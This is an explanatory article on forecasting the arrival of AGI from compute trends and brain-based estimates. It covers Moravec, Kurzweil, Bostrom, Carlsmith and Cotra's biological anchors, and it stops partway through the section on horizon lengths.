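# Forecasting AGI from Moore's Law and biological anchors, and the limits of predicting its date

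## What a forecast of AGI's date is made of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do. For decades, researchers have predicted when AGI will arrive, and some of their forecasts start from hardware. The forecaster plots how much computation developers can get, extends the trend, and finds the year it reaches the amount an AGI would need. Nobody could measure that amount directly, so forecasters have usually estimated it from biology. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in a 1988 book to predict a date of about 2010, and Ajeya Cotra used it in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy to predict about 2050.

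### What the date is a date of

AGI has no agreed test. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a threshold. A few weeks later, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis still predicted AGI for 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had said in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had trained them to do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, contrasts their view with that of Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet first.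 Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means, and would remain even if everyone agreed on what the machines can do.

Written definitions of AGI differ in what they measure. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) relays a press report that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defines it as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult instead of an economic standard. It splits human cognition into ten abilities, gives each a tenth of the marks, and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories, which limited their possible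 scores to 90%.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several such definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the definitions based on task performance. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. The same preprint cites a starker example from surveys of experts, whose median year was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labor.

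Smaller changes of wording matter too. The forecasting platform Metaculus has one question on the first "weakly general" AI system and another on the first "general" one, and in one snapshot the median forecasts were September 2027 and November 2030. Someone also has to decide whether a system qualifies. Under Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, a credible statement by the developers can be enough, and if there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

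Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, chose a target defined by its consequences. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He then listed what would probably count:

- systems that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology with effects on that scale;
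- systems that could do the tasks behind most full-time jobs, or behind more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of hiring people;
- surveillance, weapons or other AI technology that drove a change as large.

Transformative AI is mostly an easier condition to meet than AGI. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might transform the world while lacking many human abilities, so transformative AI could come first. The change would still be enormous. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. A forecast of AGI and a forecast of transformative AI therefore predict different events, even if both give the date as 2050.

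### Computation and odds

Forecasters measure computation in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A total is given in FLOP and a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), much as water is measured in litres and its flow in litres per minute. The totals are so large that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10²⁴ is a thousand times 10²¹, or three orders of magnitude more.

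Training compute is the total computation used to produce a model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, estimates that Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. A chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 80 years for that, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would need about three days. Running the finished model takes further computation with every use, but this can be small even for a model that took an enormous amount to train.

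An estimate of how many operations a brain performs per second describes the compute needed to run it. To turn that into an estimate of training compute, the forecaster has to decide how long the brain's "training" lasted, which could be the years from birth to adulthood or the whole of evolution since the first neurons. No measurement settles that choice, and it changes the total by many orders of magnitude.

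The year in the headline of a forecast is usually a median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. How widely the probability spreads around that year is equally part of the forecast. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts for a demanding milestone, a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

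These dates assume that such agreement comes this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the probability by 2050 is about 40%, and the even-odds year moves to the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they multiply the medians of two separate questions. Half of the conditional probability lies outside the 26 years from 2039 to 2065, so AGI in 2035 would not by itself refute a forecast that gives a one in four chance of a date before 2039. Karnofsky offered no median in 2016. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and added that he had seen no data or arguments that justified confidence about timing. A forecast that wide reflects a good deal of ignorance and is hard to prove wrong.

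### Three things called Moore's Law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years, the version that Afifi-Sabet (2026) quotes in *Quote of the day by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore*. Strictly speaking, Moore's Law concerns only transistor counts. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) concludes from data on processors between 1975 and 2025 that the law is "definitely slowing".

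Futurists more often have in mind the price of computation, measured by how many operations a dollar buys. For decades this price fell as transistor counts rose, because shrinking a transistor also made it faster and cheaper. Shivam reports in *Scaling to stacking, chipmakers look beyond Moore's Law to boost computing* that the cost of each new generation of chips now rises sharply. A chip may therefore carry more transistors without making each operation much cheaper. Manufacturers are also trying to improve performance by stacking chips or turning a whole silicon wafer into a single processor, so the price of computation can keep falling even after growth in transistor counts slows.

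A forecast of AGI depends most directly on the size of the largest training run, which is the developer's budget multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. Suppose the price of computation halves every two years and budgets double every year. The largest run then grows about 2.8-fold a year, and two-thirds of its doublings come from larger budgets. Real growth has been faster. In 2022, Epoch AI estimated that training compute had increased by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, whereas doubling every two years would have increased it by a factor of 64. But budgets cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely, and when they level off, the largest run will grow more slowly even if the price of computation keeps falling at the same rate.

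### Where the lines cross

To get a date, the forecaster has to compare this supply of computation with the amount AGI would require, and that requirement changes as people learn more about building AI. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a critique written as a dialogue, breaks the problem into three quantities. The first is the computing power available over time, which looks steady on a graph. The second is the growth of knowledge about cognition and algorithms, which is much harder to quantify. The third is a function that links them, giving the computation needed to create AGI at any given level of knowledge. Yudkowsky thinks "we know almost nothing" about this function.

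In symbols, let C(t) be the computation available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge in that year, and R(K) the computation required at that state of knowledge. The forecast date is the first year in which

C(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Strictly, this is the year AGI becomes affordable. Developers would still have to build it, and something other than computation might delay them.

In an invented example, the largest training run in year 0 uses 10²⁴ FLOP, and an AGI would need 10³⁰ with that year's methods. The largest run grows tenfold every three years, and better algorithms cut the requirement tenfold every six years. The gap of six orders of magnitude therefore closes by half an order of magnitude a year, and the largest run reaches the requirement in year 12. The table also shows when this would happen if the requirement was really a thousand times lower or higher than the forecaster thought.

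| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | Required, as estimated | Required, if 1,000 times lower | Required, if 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10³⁰ | 10²⁷ | 10³³ |
| 6 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ | **10²⁶** | 10³² |
| 12 | 10²⁸ | **10²⁸** | 10²⁵ | 10³¹ |
| 18 | 10³⁰ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁴ | **10³⁰** |

The method is attractive because, when growth is exponential, even a very poor estimate of the requirement can give a tolerable date. The shift in years is the error, in orders of magnitude, divided by the number of orders of magnitude by which the gap closes each year. If the gap closes by half an order of magnitude a year, an error of a factor of 1,000 moves the date by six years.

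The same error shifts the date further when growth is slower. If budgets stopped growing and the largest run took twelve years to grow tenfold, the gap would close by only a quarter of an order of magnitude a year. The crossing would move from year 12 to year 24, and a thousandfold error would shift the date by twelve years. The error may also be far larger than a thousandfold. In Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report, the central values of the lowest and highest biological estimates are about 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, a difference of thirteen orders of magnitude, or 26 years even at the faster rate.

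Some forecasters instead count better algorithms as extra compute. If methods are ten times more efficient than in the base year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 10²⁷ FLOP of "effective compute", which is compared with a requirement fixed at base-year knowledge. This gives the same crossing date as lowering the requirement when algorithms improve. But both versions treat knowledge as a steady multiplier, and neither accounts for a discovery that changes what kind of system people are trying to build.

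Critics make two charges against forecasts of this kind. The first is that the date was wrong. If the forecast named a single year, readers can check this by whether AGI arrives that year, given an agreed definition of AGI, but one outcome is weak evidence for or against a wide distribution. The second is that the method provides little information about the date, which can be true even if the date turns out right. Yudkowsky's own character in the dialogue grants that strong AI might well appear around 2010, since a broken argument can have a true conclusion. In the invented example, a forecaster who put the year-0 requirement at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times too low, and believed the gap was closing at half its real speed would still name the correct year, year 12. Testing the second charge means checking how well anyone can measure the inputs, how far a reasonable change in them moves the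 answer, and whether people who forecast this way have come closer than people who did not.

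## Dates drawn from Moore's Law and the computing power of the brain

In the early 1970s, Hans Moravec was trying to make a computer see in three dimensions, but the machine was much too slow. His advisor John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, believed that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only a few theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec (2004) recalls disagreeing in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. The laboratory's mainframe could not manage simple stereo vision in real time, so he reasoned that matching a whole nervous system would take vastly more computing power, and he tried to work out how much.

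Moravec's first estimate of the brain's computing power, in 1974, was about a trillion operations a second (10¹²), which he got by comparing switching events in the brain with switching in circuits. AI researchers were then using machines that did about a million, but Moravec thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could wire together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. In an early essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he suggested that human equivalence might follow "perhaps by the next decade", but nobody funded such a program.

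### From the retina to the brain

For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec based a new estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand the retina better than most of the brain, and roboticists had written programs that do a similar job, so he could count the instructions in such a program and treat the retina as its equivalent. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the fullest version of the calculation.

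The optic nerve has a million fibers, and each signals edges or motion in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

10⁶ detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The last step is to multiply by the size of the brain relative to the retina. In 1988 Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons, a factor of about ten thousand, and got 10¹³ operations a second. He repeated the figure in *The Universal Robot*, where he compared the brain to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. In 1998 he scaled by volume instead. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴.

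Moravec made the change because he reasoned that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice their size. It should therefore maximize computation per unit of volume, and neuron counts would mislead. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling the same retinal measurement by those counts would have put the brain at 10¹², a hundredfold lower than scaling by volume did.

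Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined positions at a rate that would require about 3 million MIPS on a general-purpose computer, or one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, in which case his effective computing power at chess would equal Deep Blue's. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and one-third or one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

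Other researchers doubted that the retina represents the rest of the brain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, an exchange that opens with Hanson (1998), Anders Sandberg pointed out that the retina is highly optimized and nearly flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He based his own estimate on the cortex's columns, groups of about 100 neurons that may act as units. Assuming about 10¹⁴ links between columns, 100 signals a second on each link and one instruction per signal, he calculated that the brain needs 10¹⁶ instructions a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that signals are the wrong thing to count because only the finished computation matters. He accepted that the retina might be more or less efficient than average brain tissue, so his estimate could be too high or too low.

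The calculation also assumes very good software. At 10¹⁴ instructions a second, each neuron gets only 1,000, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate one. He assumed programs that reproduce what a cluster of a thousand neurons does without simulating each neuron. Programmers could do that for the retina because they knew what it computes, but they did not know what most of the brain computes.

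### From the brain to a year

Moravec next plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900, using about 150 machines from mechanical calculators onward. The amount grew a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. Computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and, by his reckoning, every 12 months in the late 1990s. Moravec's curve shows Moore's Law in its looser sense, the falling price of computation, and starts decades before the first transistor.

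He chose $1,000 because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power, but he did not expect anyone to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person. His date therefore depends on a judgment about what people would pay, as well as on the brain estimate and how fast the price of computing falls.

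The predicted date depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. According to Moravec, AI programs in 1998 typically had about 500 MIPS to work with. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes between 17 and 18 doublings. Computers would reach that level around 2016 if their power doubled every year, around 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and around 2033 if it doubled every two years. Moravec predicted that home computers would have that much power before 2030.

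| Moravec's forecast | Brain (operations per second) | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, with Apollo-scale funding | In about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | Supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
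| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 personal computer | By about 2030 |

Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold, but his date for a cheap machine to match it stayed at about 2030. He explains that new price data showed costs falling faster than before, which offset the increase. Both revisions had reasons behind them, but a reader who saw only the date would not have known that two of the forecast's main inputs had changed substantially.

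### Whether Moravec predicted AI for 2010

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, has an imaginary Moravec announce in 1988 that strong AI will arrive "in 2010 or thereabouts". The failure of that prediction is Yudkowsky's first example in his argument against using biology to predict when AI will arrive. Several readers replied that Moravec had not made that prediction.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano quoted the passage he took to be the source. In it, Moravec estimates that "a humanlike computer" needs ten trillion operations a second. He writes that if progress kept its pace, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. These are dates for hardware, but Christiano thought the surrounding text implied large effects from AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. He called Yudkowsky's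 reading uncharitable. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed the book and found a forecast of human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in 40 years, or about 2028, and a suggestion that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years. Another reader had taken the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", on page 68, to refer to intelligent machines rather than computing power.

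The essayist Gwern Branwen made a similar point about the 1998 paper. Moravec did not commit to an estimate of how long it would take to turn computing power into a working system. In Branwen's view, Moravec treated the hardware as a condition for starting the research in earnest.

Moravec's other writings differ on whether AI would lag behind the hardware. *Rise of the Robots* predicted that robots with computers running 100 trillion instructions a second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, some two decades after he expected such computers to be cheap. But in the 1998 commentary he wrote of working patiently "towards AI around 2020", and in 2004 he introduced his list of hardware dates as a history of his expectations about "human level robotic intelligence", with no allowance for a lag. He never dated AI to the arrival of the $10 million supercomputer, so 2010 looks like a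 misreading. But he expected intelligence to follow fairly soon after cheap hardware, and sometimes wrote as though the two would arrive at the same time.

### Why intelligence should follow the hardware

Moravec argued from the history of robotics that machines become more capable as their computing power grows. A vision program could follow a white line with 1 MIPS, track complicated gray patches with 10, as smart bombs did, and follow a road with 100. Machines that read print and recognized speech had also improved in step with their processors. He blamed decades of disappointing AI progress on a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990, budgets per researcher shrank about as fast as computers got cheaper, so AI programs ran on about 1 MIPS for 30 years, roughly the power of an insect's brain on his scale. In his account, progress resumed when AI programs could run on more powerful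 computers.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec had chosen favorable cases. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because these fields seemed to depend on processor speed. They worked instead on problems that they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, meaning all the facts about the world that someone would have to put into the program. If they were right, faster processors would not help much. Another commentator, Wlodzislaw Duch, cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would perform each second and had produced little.

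Hanson also argued that if progress depends on the computing power each researcher has, as Moravec's theory implied, a funding body should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a model in which 1,000 researchers start with 100 MIPS each, AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computation halves every year. Each researcher then has enough computing power in about year 20. Dismissing half of the researchers and doubling the computing power of the rest brings this forward to year 19, and keeping only ten brings it forward to year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time, because discovery takes trial and error and some luck.

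That answer is a partial concession. If the number of discoveries matters, the year in which computers become fast enough is only the earliest possible date, unless someone can also estimate how many discoveries remain and how quickly people make them. Hanson asked for such an estimate, a function relating successful experiments to researchers and computing power, but Moravec's model did not include one.

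### Kurzweil and Bostrom

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought this kind of forecast to a much larger audience. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he started from the connections in the brain rather than the retina. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he used 10¹⁶ and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020. He expected the software to take longer, and predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In 2002 he publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on this forecast, which is still open.

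In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as his lower estimate of the brain's computing power. For the upper estimate, he assumed that a computer would have to simulate every neuron separately, and he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (the junctions between neurons), 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Reaching the lower estimate would take about six doublings, which at 12 to 18 months each gave a date between 2004 and 2008. The upper estimate required another ten doublings, which gave a date between 2015 and 2024. He allowed up to ten more years for such machines to become available to leading AI researchers.

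Unlike the other two, Bostrom separately estimated when the missing knowledge would arrive. He proposed copying the brain's learning methods and initial wiring, and made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would understand enough of both in about fifteen years, by 2012. He argued that the task was manageable by citing experiments on the flexibility of the cortex, since engineers would have less to copy if the cortex is mostly one general learning system. In one experiment, researchers redirected visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, and that region became sensitive to visual features.

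### How the dates turned out

Supercomputers reached the forecast speeds on time or early. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than ten trillion operations a second. Moravec had forecast in 1988 that a $10 million machine would reach that speed before 2010, so it arrived several years early. Yudkowsky credits Moravec with nearly hitting the year but puts the event in 2008, which is too late. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, within the period Bostrom forecast for the lower estimate. IBM's Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, within the period he forecast for the upper one.

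Forecasts for cheap machines are harder to check because most inexpensive computing now comes from graphics cards, whose advertised peak speeds count simple operations done in parallel. Moravec counted instructions on a general-purpose computer. By advertised peak speed, Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti offered about 1.1 × 10¹³ operations a second for $699 in 2017, well ahead of the 1988 forecast for a $1,000 machine. The RTX 5090 offered about 10¹⁴ for $1,999 in 2025, so at list prices $1,000 bought about half of what Moravec had predicted for the end of the decade. Kurzweil's hardware forecast of 10¹⁶ operations a second per $1,000 was further off. The RTX 3080 of 2020 did about 3 × 10¹³ for $699, which is more than two orders of magnitude short. Counting the chip's faster, less precise arithmetic narrows that gap but does not close it.

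The Virginia Tech supercomputer cluster had the computing power of a human brain by Moravec's 1988 estimate, but nobody had a program that would make it think like one. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that hardware had overtaken Moravec's estimate and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008 he added that he had only meant to set out a case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he thought it less than 50% likely.

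Moravec and Bostrom could fairly reply that they had never expected AI researchers to get the first such machine. In 2004 Moravec was working with vehicles whose onboard computers did about a billion operations a second, which by his estimates matches the brainpower of a guppy. Limited access may explain several years of the delay but not all of it, since the extra time Bostrom allowed for it ran out around 2015.

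The bigger omission was the computation needed to train a mind. All three dates are based only on the computing power needed to run one. Moravec had foreseen the need for training in 1998 but did not account for it in his date. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in the robot, to process the training data and then copy the results into every machine sold. If the robot's computer does 10¹⁴ operations a second, the factory's does 10¹⁷. Moravec did not say how long the training would take, but if we assume a year, the factory's computer would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to what Google used to train PaLM in 2022.

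### Four orders of magnitude

Researchers have since studied the brain estimates much more thoroughly but haven't narrowed them much. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares several methods. One starts from the brain's mechanisms. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses every second, and Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each. Multiplying these two ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

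Another method scales up from a part of the brain whose function engineers can reproduce, as Moravec did with the retina. A third method estimates an upper limit by calculating how many bits a system could erase each second on the brain's 20 watts, given the minimum energy that physics requires for each erasure. Assuming the right software, which might be very hard to create, Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and that the probability of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is below 10%.

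The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ covers four orders of magnitude, or about 13 doublings. The low and high ends are 13 years apart if the available computation doubles every year, and 27 years apart if it doubles every two years. A forecaster who accepted the method and knew the price curve perfectly could still be unable to choose between 2025 and 2050. Bostrom reported that a calculation based on early auditory processing also came to 10¹⁴, which suggests that the estimate from the retina is not an outlier. But hearing and vision are both sensory systems, and engineers chose them because their functions were easy to understand, so their agreement is only limited evidence about the rest of the brain.

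Simulating the brain in more detail takes even more computing power. In 2005 Bostrom calculated that the Blue Brain project, an attempt to simulate brain tissue with realistic neurons, would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second for an entire brain, a hundred times the upper end of his own range. Forecasters who think AI must copy the brain's biology will therefore calculate a much later date than those who think it need only match what the brain achieves.

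### Whether the price curve holds

Moravec's curve kept rising for decades because of a mechanism that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. If engineers halve a transistor's length, width and voltage, it switches twice as fast and uses a quarter of the power. Four times as many fit in the same area, so the chip does more work without getting hotter. This stopped working around 2005 because small transistors leak current, and engineers could not keep lowering the voltage without making the leakage worse. Processor clock speeds, which had been rising quickly, levelled off at a few billion cycles a second.

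Manufacturers kept adding transistors and used them to do more operations in parallel. This helps only with work that divides into many independent pieces, such as graphics and neural networks, which is largely why graphics chips became the standard hardware for AI. Bostrom had expected in 1998 that brain-like computation would suit parallel machines. For tasks that must proceed one step at a time, improvement slowed sharply in the mid-2000s, and a forecast that depended on serial speed would have failed.

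Even for parallel work, improvement has been slower than the yearly doubling Moravec saw in the late 1990s. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. The operations per second that a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years, or about every two years for the processors that AI researchers used. Epoch AI later put the improvement for AI chips at around 30% a year, a doubling time of a little over two and a half years. At two and a half years per doubling, it takes 33 years to get from the low end of Carlsmith's brain estimates to the high end.

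Nobody has shown that time itself makes technology cheaper. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different rule, after noticing that the cost of airplanes fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Quan Bui and Jessika Trancik (2013) compared Wright's law with Moore's Law, treated as a steady fall in cost over time, using historical data for 62 technologies. They fitted each rule to the data up to successive points in the past and compared its predictions with what happened next. Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's Law close behind.

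Wright's law and Moore's Law give similar results because production usually grows exponentially. In Wright's law, cost is proportional to x⁻ᵇ, where x is the total produced so far and b measures how quickly people learn. If x grows as eᵍᵗ, cost falls as e⁻ᵇᵍᵗ, which is Moore's Law. The data fit both laws equally well while production keeps growing at the same rate g, but the laws give different forecasts when growth changes. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts cost by 20%, so three doublings roughly halve it. If total production doubles every year, cost halves in about three years. If sales weaken and total production doubles only every two years, cost halves in about six. Under Wright's law, a forecast of chip prices in 2050 therefore depends on how many chips people will buy.

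### How forecast error grows with distance

Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how far such an extrapolation is likely to miss. They used data on 53 technologies and treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a drift. Each year it moves by a constant average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version, where the shocks are independent, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

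K² (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of past yearly changes that the forecaster used to estimate the trend. (Farmer and Lafond add a further correction because K also has to come from the data.) The first term, τ, is the accumulation of future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the trend. A small error in the slope does little harm next year, but it grows in proportion to the distance, so its square grows as τ².

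In a hypothetical case, price-performance doubles every two and a half years, a rise of 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. The typical yearly shock is 0.1 orders of magnitude, about 26%, and the forecaster estimates the trend from 15 yearly changes. Five years ahead, the typical error is 0.1 × √(5 + 25/15), or 0.26 orders of magnitude. That is a factor of 1.8, or about two years of progress. Thirty years ahead, the typical error is 0.1 × √(30 + 900/15), or 0.95 orders of magnitude, a factor of nine. An error of that size moves the date at which computation reaches a given price by about eight years in either direction. Uncertainty about the slope accounts for two-thirds of the variance at thirty years.

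Farmer and Lafond found that real technologies are somewhat less predictable than this, because shocks in neighboring years tend to be correlated, which widens the errors. The formula also assumes that the future will resemble the past, and it has no term for an event like the end of Dennard scaling. In 1998, Bostrom had similarly judged that Moore's Law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. Even so, the price of computation is the easier part of the forecast. In the example, uncertainty about prices over thirty years shifts the date by about eight years, while the dates implied by the two ends of Carlsmith's range are 33 years apart at the same rate of progress.

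## How the biological anchors model reaches its date

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) accounts for the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), which Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom had left out of their dates. Cotra used six biological quantities to guess how much computation training would take with the methods of 2020, then estimated when a developer could afford it.

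Cotra shared the draft on the forum LessWrong in September 2020. In the accompanying note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that she had focused on the model's structure and had not settled many of its inputs.

### The event the model dates

In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her model estimates when a developer could afford to train a single AI system that would have this effect once many copies of it were at work, rather than directly estimating when growth will speed up.

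Ajeya Cotra uses the year when training transformative AI becomes affordable as a proxy for the year it arrives, but she told Filan that the two might differ. Transformative AI could come earlier if developers got the same effect from several specialized models, perhaps with some hand-written code, or later if they had enough computation but lacked suitable data or training environments.

### From a brain to a training run

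Three of the six anchors start from a neural network about as powerful as the brain. Cotra uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, in line with Carlsmith's report, and raises it to 10¹⁶ for the model. She explained to Filan that a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10. But human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's, which might increase it by a factor of 100. For example, solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves do but are far more expensive to make.

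The 10¹⁶ figure is in FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in a second. For a language model, a subjective second covers three or four words of text, however fast the hardware runs.

The next step is to estimate the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. In typical networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network processes an input. Cotra judged from human speech, reading and reaction times that the model would need to process an input between 0.1 and 10 times a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She expected developers to keep the number of parameters down, because smaller networks need less data, and settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per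 second. That gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

Larger networks need more training examples. Cotra used a scaling law, a formula fitted to results from existing models, and one of her own examples has the values

number of examples = 1,700 × P⁰·⁸,

where P is the number of parameters. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters this comes to about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, or roughly two per parameter.

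The last input is the horizon length, how much experience one training example takes. More exactly, it is how long the model has to act before the trainer can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. The total is then

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples.

With a horizon of 32 seconds, training takes 10¹⁶ × 32 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³² FLOP. Cotra divided the possible horizons into three bands, each covering a factor of a thousand, and made each band a separate anchor. Her own medians are somewhat lower, and come from distributions for all the inputs rather than single values.

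| Horizon | Range | Middle value | Multiplying the values above (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ |

The estimate of the brain's computing power enters this calculation twice, because a more powerful network needs both more computation per example and more examples. Raising the estimate tenfold multiplies the total computation by 10 × 10⁰·⁸, or about 63. The brain estimates span four orders of magnitude, so the training requirement spans about seven, even with the horizon fixed.

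### Seconds or years per example

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Learning to write grammatical English has a horizon close to a single word. Customer service might have a horizon of a few minutes at most, since calls are short and the right reply often depends only on what the customer just said. She expected short-horizon models to do a good deal of useful work like this.

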